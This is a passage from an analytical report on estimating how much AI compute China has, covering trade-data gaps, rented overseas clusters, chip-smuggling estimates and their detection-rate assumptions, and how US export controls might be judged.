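Whichever explanation is right, an analyst mapping the world's chips has to decide whether to count the missing $3.2 billion of servers in Malaysia, as Malaysia's records indicate, or in China, as China's do. If all of that money had been spent on H100s at $32,000 each, it would have bought 100,000 of them, or half a percent of the world's compute. That amount hardly affects China's share, but it matters much more for an estimate of Malaysia's.

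Hong Kong raises a similar problem because it keeps its own customs statistics. Beijing has effectively blocked H200 imports to the mainland, but companies have reportedly stockpiled many of the chips in Hong Kong, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Whether those chips count as being in China depends on the definition used, and they could move to the mainland quickly if Beijing lifted the block.

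### Counting machines instead of shipments

Epoch AI has also compiled a census of AI supercomputers from public information, but it covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites Epoch AI estimates that give shares of about 70% for the United States and 15% for China. *Compute Power by Geography*, a small Visuals for Humans site that uses the census, gives 77.6% and 10.8%. It includes only 482 of the 786 clusters because the others lacked a confirmed location or performance figure.

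Low coverage would not distort these shares much if it were the same in every country. The American total in Visuals for Humans' figures is 7.2 times the Chinese total. The true ratio would also be 7.2 if the census found 15% of the capacity in both countries, but it would be 3.6 if the census found 20% of American capacity and only 10% of Chinese capacity. Chinese operators have had good reason to disclose less about their machines since the export controls began, so the census probably misses a larger share of Chinese capacity than of American capacity. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the census figures for China as a lower bound and leave China out of their chart of planned clusters.

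The OECD counts cloud regions, the groups of data centres from which large cloud companies serve an area, and notes which types of AI chip customers can rent in each. This can show that a country has no advanced chips for rent, which is useful for a government thinking about building computing capacity. But it doesn't measure how much compute a country has, since a region with a hundred H100s counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. It also misses clusters that companies build for themselves, including those Meta and SpaceXAI use to train their models.

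A single large site is easier to study than a country's total compute. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site near Memphis that Epoch calls the world's largest AI data centre. The estimate is some guide to how much compute a Chinese developer could use in one place, but very little guide to the national total, because China could have many medium-sized sites and no giant one.

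As with OpenAI's power capacity, a compute estimate for a single site also depends on which chips it contains. The Horinger site uses Huawei's Ascend chips, whose rated speeds are disputed.

### China's official total

The Chinese government publishes a total for what it calls "intelligent computing power", which Tao reports was 788 exaflops in June 2025. One exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second, and an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so this is equivalent to roughly 790,000 H100s. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a speech on a Chinese government website that gives 1,590 exaflops for the end of the year, or about 1.6 million H100s.

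These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 1.8 million H100e that Zakaria places in China. The June total is based on 16-bit operations, whereas H100e is based on 8-bit operations wherever a chip can perform them. The H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so a chip with no 8-bit mode counts as twice as many H100s in a 16-bit comparison as it does in H100e. The reader quoted the year-end figure without a precision. If it counted 8-bit operations, it would equal only about 800,000 H100s, and there would have been no growth since June.

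It is also unclear which chips a national total covers. A total with no breakdown by chip could include old graphics cards and small inference chips, which Epoch AI's count of leading chips leaves out. Owners of smuggled chips have little reason to report them. A total for chips in China would not include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Private forecasts in the same unit have also changed. According to Tao, the market research company IDC expected China to reach 1,037 exaflops by the end of 2025. The Global Times article *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* says that a later report by IDC and the server maker Inspur projects 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026, an increase of 87.9%. That implies about 1,370 exaflops for 2025, roughly a third more than the earlier forecast. China may have built faster than IDC expected, or IDC may have changed what it counts.

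### Two estimates that agree at 2.8 million

Zakaria built his estimate from the supply side, by adding up chips from four sources. He gives a median and a 90% interval for each:

| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

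Legal imports are the best documented, since the sellers are public companies and Nvidia designed several chips specially for the Chinese market. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, the most numerous of these chips, but each counts as only 0.15 H100e because Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed to comply with the export controls. The H20 still has a lot of fast memory, which matters more than arithmetic speed for much of the work of running finished models. Zakaria thinks it is arguably better than an H100 for this work. If each H20 counted as one H100, China's total would rise from 2.8 to 4.1 million H100e, so the choice of unit affects the estimate about as much as any of the missing data.

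For Chinese-made chips, Zakaria relies on company reports and Epoch AI's data. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e. The main uncertainties are how to convert Huawei's chips into H100e and whether the chips perform as promised.

In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino estimated China's compute from the demand side, and the two did not share their numbers until both had finished. He began with the work that Chinese AI systems do:

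1. Running finished models takes 237,000 H100e working continuously. Business customers are the largest group, at about 50,000. The 300 million people who use AI only casually need about 1,000.
2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so this work requires 431,000 installed H100e.
3. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. Each training chip provides 2,336 useful hours, which is four months at 80% utilisation, so training requires another 128,000 H100e.
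4. Together that makes about 558,000 H100e. Corvino assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are working at any moment, the rest being in transit, awaiting installation, in reserve or idle between training runs. Dividing by 0.2 gives 2.8 million.

The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because four fifths of Corvino's total comes from the assumption in the last step. He considers values from 10% to 30% plausible, which give totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. At 30%, his total would be close to the 1.8 million that Zakaria places inside China, which excludes chips rented abroad. The demand-side estimate therefore can't confirm that Chinese companies rent a million H100e abroad. It also fits rented chips poorly, since customers don't normally rent chips that are still being shipped.

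If Corvino's workload figures are right, China could hardly have fewer than about 560,000 H100e. But those figures are also rough. He is least sure of the 45,000 H100e he allows for surveillance, military and industrial systems, and he increased the Chinese developer DeepSeek's published training time by half because he thinks Chinese labs understate their training times.

### How much China rents abroad

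Zakaria estimated rented compute by listing overseas clusters linked to Chinese companies and estimating a range of sizes for each. Some of these clusters are well documented, but the largest uncertainty comes from one that Oracle supplies to ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. He then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered rentals. The evidence for that multiplier is necessarily thin. He asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would tell him.

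Later estimates put the amount at about the same level but give it a smaller share of China's total:

| Estimate | Rented compute (H100e) | Share of China's compute |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, spring 2026 | 1.03 million (0.6–1.8 million) | 36% |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | About 1 million | Nearly a quarter |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million in large clusters | About a fifth |
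| *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* | 0.67 million to about 9 million | Not given |

The falling share doesn't mean Chinese companies were renting less. If 1.2 million H100e is a fifth of China's compute, the total must be around 6 million, more than twice ChinaTalk's spring figure. China had acquired more chips since the spring, and ChinaTalk had built a new model, so the two shares don't form a trend. The Institute for Progress estimates a similar share but a total of only 4.6 million. It expects rented compute to reach 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027, out of a total of 8.8 million.

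The very wide range in the last row comes from a different method. The post starts with the 16 million H100e held by American cloud companies, subtracts what American AI developers rent, and estimates how much of the remainder Chinese customers could be using. The upper limit of 9 million mainly shows how little the cloud companies have disclosed.

Evidence from Malaysia makes a figure near the bottom of that range more plausible. People in the industry think about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. At the power ratings given earlier for H100s and GB200s, 0.7 gigawatts would support between 480,000 and 850,000 H100e if all of it went to AI chips, though some of it surely runs ordinary servers. Separately, ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data on individual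 sites to estimate that Johor and Batam sites with probable Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026.

Rented chips matter more for training advanced models than their share of the total suggests, because they are in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk's November article estimates that a third of the compute Chinese developers could use to train their most advanced models is rented. In the spring, Zakaria thought long-distance delays would probably rule out large-scale training on rented chips. That argument was weak because chips exchange data mostly with each other during training, rather than with China. Later reporting also contradicts it. Hindustan Times describes sophisticated Chinese operations for training models overseas. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that finds signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in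 six leading models from four Chinese developers. Chinese companies can get those chips only by renting or smuggling them.

### Which record would narrow the total most

Zakaria's interval for China's total, 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, is what one gets by adding up the lower ends of his four components and then the upper ends. That would be right only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction at once. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel. A simple approximation takes the distance from each median to the lower end of its interval, squares the four distances, adds them and takes the square root. In thousands of H100e, in the order of Zakaria's table:

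√(65² + 258.5² + 344² + 426²) ≈ 609

The same calculation for the upper ends gives 1,203. The total is then 2.84 million, with an interval of about 2.2 to 4.0 million. To see which missing record would help most, suppose that a perfect record for one component confirmed its median, and repeat the calculation without that component's error:

| Component fixed at its median | Interval for the total (million H100e) | Width (million H100e) | Reduction in width |
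|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.23–4.04 | 1.81 | – |
| Legal imports | 2.24–4.04 | 1.80 | Under 1% |
| Chinese-made chips | 2.34–4.03 | 1.69 | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 2.29–3.65 | 1.36 | 25% |
| Chips rented abroad | 2.41–3.76 | 1.36 | 25% |
| Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad | 2.49–3.07 | 0.57 | 68% |

Exact figures for smuggling and for renting would narrow the estimate equally. If the ends of the intervals are added instead, as in Zakaria's range, knowing the renting figure reduces the width by 1.20 million and knowing the smuggling figure reduces it by 1.15 million. Sales figures for Nvidia's legal exports are the easiest to improve, but better ones would barely narrow the estimate. A real record would probably not match the median exactly, so it would shift the estimate as well as narrow it.

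Errors in the estimates of smuggled chips and of chips rented to Chinese companies abroad may not be independent. If investigators lose track of a batch of chips in Malaysia, an analyst might count it as smuggled when it is still there and rented to a Chinese company, or count it as rented when it has been smuggled. Either mistake would make one estimate too high and the other too low, so a good record of either smuggling or rentals would help correct both.

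The tie disappears if the estimate counts only chips located in China. That excludes rented chips and gives 1.8 million H100e, with an interval of about 1.4 to 2.7 million. Knowing the exact number of smuggled chips would narrow the interval to between 1.5 and 2.0 million, but records of cloud customers would not narrow it.

Some policy decisions don't require an estimate of China's total compute. For example, an American official with enough staff to police smuggling or rentals, but not both, might want to know which gives China more compute. Assuming lognormal errors, as in the comparison of OpenAI and DeepMind, Zakaria's figures imply an 89% chance that rentals give it more. Using Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling instead lowers the chance to about 76%. Either figure favours starting with rentals if the two are equally easy to police.

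For rented compute, no public record lists the chips at each overseas site and the companies using them. A few operators could supply much of this information. By ChinaTalk's count, three data centres in Johor, run by DayOne and Bridge Data Centres, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. DayOne has disclosed that 69% of its revenue comes from one global technology company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. Chinese rentals from small cloud companies would be harder to measure. Zakaria had heard many accounts of Chinese customers pressing such companies for compute, but he could not find out how many companies had agreed.

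## Estimating how many controlled chips reach China illegally

Smuggled chips add about as much uncertainty to estimates of China's compute as rented ones do. Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens, though it once claimed that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) adds that Huang said Nvidia had complied with the export controls. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he denied that Nvidia had ever knowingly diverted chips and blamed a long supply chain, saying the smuggling happens among "our customers' customers' customer".

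Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It calculates the number in two ways, one starting with chips that left the legal supply chain and the other with chips on sale in China. Every smuggled chip passes through both stages, so the two results should roughly agree.

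### Adding up the known cases

The first calculation starts with twelve alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100e. The Super Micro case (about 141,000 H100e) and the Megaspeed case (about 111,000) account for almost 90% of that total. The other ten add up to about 30,000, and the smallest involves a student who dealt in six chips.

The evidence in the Super Micro case is fairly strong. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker, a sales manager and a contractor with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that the co-founder,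 Wally Liaw, denies the charges and that Super Micro is not a defendant.

The plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but the quantity diverted is less certain. Prosecutors explicitly placed only $510 million of servers in China, all from April and May 2025, but they also alleged that most of the servers bought by the intermediary company went there. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion was diverted.

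Press reports say Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at its sites. The roughly 50,000 chips unaccounted for are the evidence of possible diversion to China, but some or all of them could have been in transit, in storage or at a site Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's estimate of how many went to China ranges from none to all of them.

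Later events have increased suspicion of Megaspeed but have not improved the count. The US government blacklisted the company in November 2026, and the Justice Department is investigating it. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list because inspectors could not see some shipments, but had found no proof of smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced Megaspeed's ownership and concluded that the ultimate owners may have ties to China. Such ties could explain a motive, but they do not help locate the 50,000 chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

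The case total could therefore be too high or too low. If Megaspeed still has all its chips and only the $510 million of Super Micro servers reached China, the total falls from 282,000 H100e to about 59,000. Taking the middle of Epoch AI's range for each of the two large cases gives about 191,000. Epoch AI also assumes that the reporting is about 80% accurate overall, which lowers the total to 153,000.

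### The detection rate

Those are only the cases that have come to light. To include the rest, Epoch AI divides by the detection rate, the share of all diversion that has come to public notice:

total smuggled = known chips that reached China ÷ detection rate

The result depends almost entirely on the rate chosen:

| Detection rate | Total from the 282,000 H100e alleged | Total from the 153,000 H100e left after discounts |
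|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.82 million | 1.53 million |
| 25% | 1.13 million | 0.61 million |
| 60% | 0.47 million | 0.26 million |
| 80% | 0.35 million | 0.19 million |

If the twelve known cases account for 10% of the smuggling rather than 80%, the estimated total is eight times larger. The list of cases provides little evidence for choosing between the two figures.

Nobody can measure the detection rate for smuggled chips directly, because that would require knowing how many were smuggled. Epoch AI based its central value of about 25% on studies of other crimes, which put detection at 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling involves financial fraud. Investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments, long after it was possible to stop them.

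Comparing chip smuggling to tax evasion is reasonable, but it's a weak basis for such an important estimate. A tax office can audit a random sample of returns to find out how much evasion its ordinary work misses, but no one has published a random check of exported AI chips. Tax offices also have legal powers over the people they investigate, whereas a diverted server may pass through several countries whose authorities share little information.

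A single detection rate also treats large and small schemes alike. At 25%, every known H100e implies three unknown ones, so there would have to be several undiscovered operations as large as Super Micro's, or a great many small ones. Suppose instead that investigators eventually find nearly every very large scheme but miss three quarters of the small ones. Then only the 30,000 H100e in small cases need scaling up. Before any discounts, the total would be 252,000 + 30,000 ÷ 0.25 = 372,000 H100e, about a third of the 1.13 million from a uniform rate.

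The detection rate also changes over time. The Commerce Department put a hold on Super Micro shipments long before the indictment made the allegations public, and other investigations may still be secret. When a new case from 2025 emerges, an analyst who keeps the rate at 25% will raise the estimated total by four times the size of the case, even though investigators may just have found a larger share of the same total.

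Epoch AI's main text gives a range of 10% to 80% for the rate, with a median of 25%, but a note gives 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. If the simulation uses a lognormal distribution, as it does for the number of sellers in China, the median is the square root of the product of the range's two ends. That gives √(0.10 × 0.60) ≈ 24.5% for the note's range, matching the note's median, and 28.3% for the main text's range, compared with the stated 25%.

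The published results fit the text better. Epoch AI estimates that about 530,000 H100e were diverted, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Starting from 153,000 and allowing for the other uncertainties, a rate of 10% to 80% gives about 540,000 with the same interval. A rate of 10% to 60% gives about 620,000, with an interval of 240,000 to 1.7 million. This reconstruction assumes every quantity within Epoch AI's ranges for Super Micro and Megaspeed is equally likely, so it doesn't prove which range the code uses. The difference matters mainly at the lower end, since both versions allow rates as low as 10%.

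With either range, the detection rate accounts for more than 80% of the variance in the reconstructed estimate on a logarithmic scale. Court verdicts that resolved every known case would therefore narrow the estimate very little.

### Chips on sale in China

Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so sellers advertise them and reporters can find them. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25. A month later The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips, and spoke to 11. Epoch AI uses such reports for its second calculation:

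chips smuggled = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of smuggled chips that go through sellers

For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It assumes that 57% to 96% of smuggled chips go through them, with a median of 82%, because some Chinese companies probably arrange their own imports. The geometric midpoints of the first two ranges give a rough idea of the result:

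75 × 1,565 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips

The simulation will tend to give a higher number than this because a few very large sellers raise the average above the typical figure. Sales per seller are the weakest input, and the top of their range is nearly 60 times the bottom. Reporters can only ask sellers who are willing to talk, and those sellers may exaggerate. If one broker supplies another and both report the sale, the estimate counts the same chips twice.

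In April 2025, the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought over $1 billion of AI chips into China in the following three months, nearly $400 million of them through a single reseller. Epoch AI allows for larger sellers in that period and widens its estimate of the number of sellers in 2025 to between 20 and 200.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tried to count stock instead of sales. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave a quantity, listings for servers averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for separate cards about 400. This implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable.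 Sellers can advertise chips before obtaining them, and several sellers can offer the same batch.

Epoch AI's resale calculation gives about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines this with the diversion estimate by repeatedly drawing a value from each and taking a weighted average. It gives diversion more weight because the diversion cases include specific quantities. The final estimate is 660,000.

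Averaging the two estimates makes the combined range narrower than either original range. Its upper end is 5.5 times its lower end, compared with about 9 times for diversion and 10 times for resale. The range narrows because a very high draw from one estimate is usually averaged with a more ordinary draw from the other, which is reasonable if the errors are independent. An analyst unsure which method to trust could instead pick one of the two at random for each draw. With equal chances and lognormal errors, that would give a range of about 200,000 to 1.9 million H100e, so some of the apparent precision comes from how Epoch AI combines the estimates.

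### Three estimates with shared sources

The two other main public estimates are lower but well within Epoch AI's range:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | About 140,000 | Uses the CNAS figure | 169,000 |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e in 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e in 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |

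The CNAS estimate for 2024 is very uncertain, ranging from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand. CNAS extrapolated it from cases reported in the press. ChinaTalk used this estimate for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI took its number of sellers for 2024 and its usual sales per seller from CNAS. Both later estimates also use the Super Micro allegations and the Financial Times report. An error in one of these inputs could therefore shift two or three of the estimates in the same direction, so their agreement only weakly supports the total.

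Other prominent claims are based on the same journalism. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen cited The Information's interviews with eight smuggling networks, each of which gave evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. CNAS also relies on that outlet's reporting.

A single case can change these models' estimates substantially. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Super Micro allegations became public. Including the same case doubles the total in Epoch AI's list.

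Much of the disagreement between ChinaTalk and Epoch AI is about which types of chips smugglers carried. For 2025, ChinaTalk's figures average 1.44 H100e per chip and Epoch AI's average 1.71, because Epoch AI believes that about half were Blackwells. With ChinaTalk's mix, Epoch AI's 280,000 chips would have come to about 404,000 H100e. So about 92,000 of the 168,000 H100e difference between the two estimates comes from the number of chips, and 76,000 comes from their type. Epoch AI has good reasons for its mix. The Financial Times found the B200 to be the most sought-after and widely available chip, and most of Megaspeed's missing chips also seem to be Blackwells.

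ChinaTalk's figure for 2024 also has a conversion problem. It counts each of the 140,000 chips as one H100, but in the CNAS model about a third were older A100s, which have less than a third of an H100's computing power. Epoch AI accounts for this difference and converts the CNAS figure to 103,000 H100e, which would reduce ChinaTalk's two-year total to about 415,000.

Epoch AI's data on chip owners cannot serve as a separate check either. According to its *Changelog* (2026), Epoch AI added estimates of smuggled chips to that dataset on 30 April, the day after it published its smuggling report.

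### Estimating unseen cases from two lists

In some fields, researchers can estimate how much they have missed by comparing two incomplete lists. Suppose police know of 40 stolen cars, an insurer knows of 30, and 12 are on both lists. The insurer has found 12 of the police's 40 cars, or 30%. If it has also found 30% of all stolen cars, there must be 100. In general,

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the lists, m is the number of items on both, and N is the estimated total. The formula needs no borrowed detection rate, which makes it attractive here. It does require that being on one list makes an item neither more nor less likely to be on the other.

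Epoch AI lists diversion cases totaling 282,000 H100e. It also lists resale reports, and those that give quantities total about 53,000 H100e, including 44,000 from the Financial Times report. Five small cases, totaling about 9,200 H100e, are on both lists, but nobody knows how many of the Financial Times' chips came from the diversion cases. The newspaper repeatedly mentioned Super Micro servers but also found Dell and Asus ones, and gave no proportions. Even the Super Micro servers could have come through smugglers not involved in those cases.

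| Share of the Financial Times' chips also in the diversion cases | m (H100e) | Estimated total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,200 | 1.63 million |
| Half | 31,200 | 481,000 |
| All | 53,200 | 282,000 |

The unknown overlap leaves nearly as wide a range as the detection rate did. The lists also aren't independent. The five small cases appear on both because the same sources described how the chips left the supply chain and how they were sold in China. This makes m too large and the estimated total too small. Schemes that are good at avoiding both prosecutors and reporters would be missing from both lists, which also makes the estimated total too small.

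Serial numbers could resolve the unknown overlap, as a recent case shows. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a Chinese company had offered a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre as collateral for a loan. The filing gave a serial number, and a public warranty database identified the manufacturer as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. CNA's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* reports that Gigabyte then matched the number to its shipment to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte said it did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai.

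There is evidence of this rack from both ends of the route. If prosecutors published the serial numbers of diverted servers and someone collected the serial numbers of servers found in China, analysts could count the overlap instead of guessing it. They would still have to consider whether the two lists were independent.

The Shanghai evidence is much less useful for estimating quantity. CNA also cites a Reuters report that companies linked to Alice Huang, who controlled Megaspeed until August 2025, had used up to $270 million of AI computing equipment to raise money in China. Much of it was listed at the same data centre. Even if all of it were restricted hardware from Megaspeed, it would be worth about a sixth as much as the missing chips, which Epoch AI values at $1.7 billion. Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* reports that Bloomberg has no evidence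 that Megaspeed itself diverted chips to the site.

### The gap in Malaysia's trade figures

Trade statistics could offer a more independent check because they don't depend on reporters or prosecutors. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.2 billion more in server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded in server exports to China, and Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If the $3.2 billion gap consisted of AI servers with the same value per H100e as those in the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, it would represent 180,000 to 210,000 H100e, close to a third of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling.

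Different recording rules could produce such a gap without any smuggling. Malaysia also makes many servers, and some could be ordinary ones that reach China legally through Singapore or Hong Kong. TrendForce (2025), citing Taiwan's Economic Daily News, reports that Wiwynn began mass production of server racks in Johor in 2023, and that a new Super Micro plant there began shipping in late 2024, with a capacity of up to 5,000 racks a month. At full capacity, that plant alone would produce $3.2 billion of racks a year if each was worth about $53,000.

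The rules for recording origin also weaken the Malaysian gap as evidence of smuggling. A server made in Taiwan and diverted through Malaysia should appear in China's figures as an import from Taiwan. It would add to the gap only if the import papers named Malaysia as its origin. So the gap could include legal trade and leave out much of the smuggling.

Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $3.4 million in March 2023, Tom's Hardware reported. This increase doesn't establish how many chips reached China illegally either, because Malaysia was rapidly building data centres that needed such systems.

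Analysts could test the innocent explanation by checking whether a similar gap existed before the export controls created a reason to smuggle, and by looking for the missing servers in Singapore's and Hong Kong's records of imports from Malaysia. The value per machine would also help to separate AI servers from ordinary ones. Until someone publishes such tests, the gap is compatible with large-scale smuggling but is only weak evidence for it. Adding the gap to the case total could also count Megaspeed's missing chips twice, since they were supposed to be in Malaysia.

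### Small counts from official records

Researchers who count only chips named in documents find small quantities. C4ADS used Chinese government records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments in trade data, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. AEOW/INPACT (2025), another investigative group, found six shipments worth $642,060.

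At the universities' average price of about $30,000 per chip, C4ADS's 50 shipments would contain about 440 chips, or roughly one for every thousand that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled. This doesn't count against Epoch AI's estimate, because these searches can only find chips that are named in paperwork. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. Its search would probably have found a similar number of records whether the total was 290,000 H100e or 1.6 million, so the findings do little to show which is closer. They are better evidence about buyers. Most of the institutions C4ADS identified have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

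Malaysian seizures are also small. In October 2026 customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport intercepted 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth $12.2 million. The servers had come from one Asian country and were bound for another under a false description, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* puts the total for at least five cases linked to the same network at over $25 million. Epoch AI rightly leaves smuggling attempts known to have failed out of its case list, because intercepted chips never became part of China's compute, but seizures are the right data for estimating how often customs officers stop a shipment.

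### Decisions that depend on the total

Some decisions don't require a precise estimate of smuggling. CNAS supported raising BIS's budget from $191 million to $313 million, arguing in part that several known cases from 2024 could each have brought a penalty of over $200 million. If courts imposed such penalties and the government collected them, one or two cases a year would cover the increase, whether investigators had found 10% of smuggling or 80%.

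Epoch AI's range for the detection rate includes both 10% and values near 80%, which makes it harder to decide how the agency should use the money. If the rate is near 80%, investigators already find most schemes, and their main problem is acting before the chips leave, so faster inspections would help more than a wider search. At 10%, most of the trade is still hidden, and a programme that rewards informants, which CNAS also proposes, looks more valuable.

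The most useful missing record would be the results of inspecting a random sample of exported chips. Suppose BIS chose 400 AI servers at random from those sold to Southeast Asia and could not find 40 of them. The estimated share missing would be 10%, with a 90% interval of about 7.5% to 12.5%. Multiplying that share by the number sold would give the total missing in that region to within about 25%, a much narrower range than one whose ends differ by a factor of 5.5.

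Such a sample would count missing servers, but BIS would still have to find out where they went to know how many were smuggled. The inspectors would also need a reliable way to identify each machine. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that Sun lied to a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect servers that were already in China.

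## Estimating what the export controls have changed

Even an exact count of smuggled chips would not show whether American export controls work. Smuggling is leakage, meaning chips that reach China despite the rules. The effect of the rules is a difference:

effect on China's chips = chips China has − chips China would have had without the controls

Estimating the effect of the controls requires knowing how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without them, which nobody can observe. Suppose, with invented figures, that they would have bought 3 million chips, but under the controls they buy 500,000 legally and smuggle 700,000. More than half of their chips have leaked through the controls, but the controls have still reduced their total by 1.8 million. Conversely, if Beijing would have kept the same chips out anyway, there could be no leakage and also no effect.

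### Five meanings of "working"

The Commerce Department reopened sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026, while Congress was considering limits on Chinese access to rented chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called these mixed signals about what the United States is trying to accomplish. People who argue about the controls often have different outcomes in mind:

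| Outcome | What public evidence suggests | Why the controls may not be the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chips acquired | China has a small share of the world's compute | Chinese companies also spend much less |
| Cost | Chinese buyers pay more for the same computing power | Prices also depend on world supply |
| Domestic production | Huawei is growing fast but makes far less than Nvidia | China wanted its own chips before the controls |
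| Gap between models | Several months, or almost nothing, depending on the measure | Chinese developers learn from American models |
| Military use | Chinese researchers describe military uses of AI | Such uses may need few chips |

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that controls affect a whole industry more than a single training run. A developer short of chips can put most of them into one important model, but then has fewer left for experiments and customers. A strong Chinese model is therefore weak evidence that the controls have failed on other outcomes.

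Military use is the hardest outcome to assess, although BIS gave Chinese military modernisation as a reason for its first rules. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Chinese institutions already use, or propose to use, distilled models (models trained on the output of other models) for surveillance and military and cyber operations. Chip controls don't stop anyone from copying an American model's answers, and running a finished model for one military system may take very few chips.

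### The rules as before-and-after comparisons

Washington has changed the controls often, so it is tempting to compare the months before and after each change. Something else interfered each time.

| Date | Change | What spoils the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Nvidia sells slower versions; ChatGPT appears a month later and demand for chips surges |
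| October 2023 | BIS changes its measure of a chip and covers more countries | Nvidia designs the H20 to fit the new limits |
| December 2024 | BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory | Chinese companies have already stockpiled it |
| April 2025 | BIS requires licences for the H20 | The restriction lasts about three months, and smuggling grows |
| July 2025 | Washington allows the H20 again | Beijing restricts purchases |
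| January 2026 | BIS reviews H200 licences case by case | Beijing limits imports |
| November 2026 | BIS limits remote access and adds five licence countries | American developers crack down on distillation at about the same time |

The 2022 rule partly judged a chip by its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia could comply by slowing the connections without reducing the chip's computing power. The 2023 rule replaced that test with one based on performance density, which relates a chip's computing power to its size, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. It also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to try to stop shipments through intermediaries.

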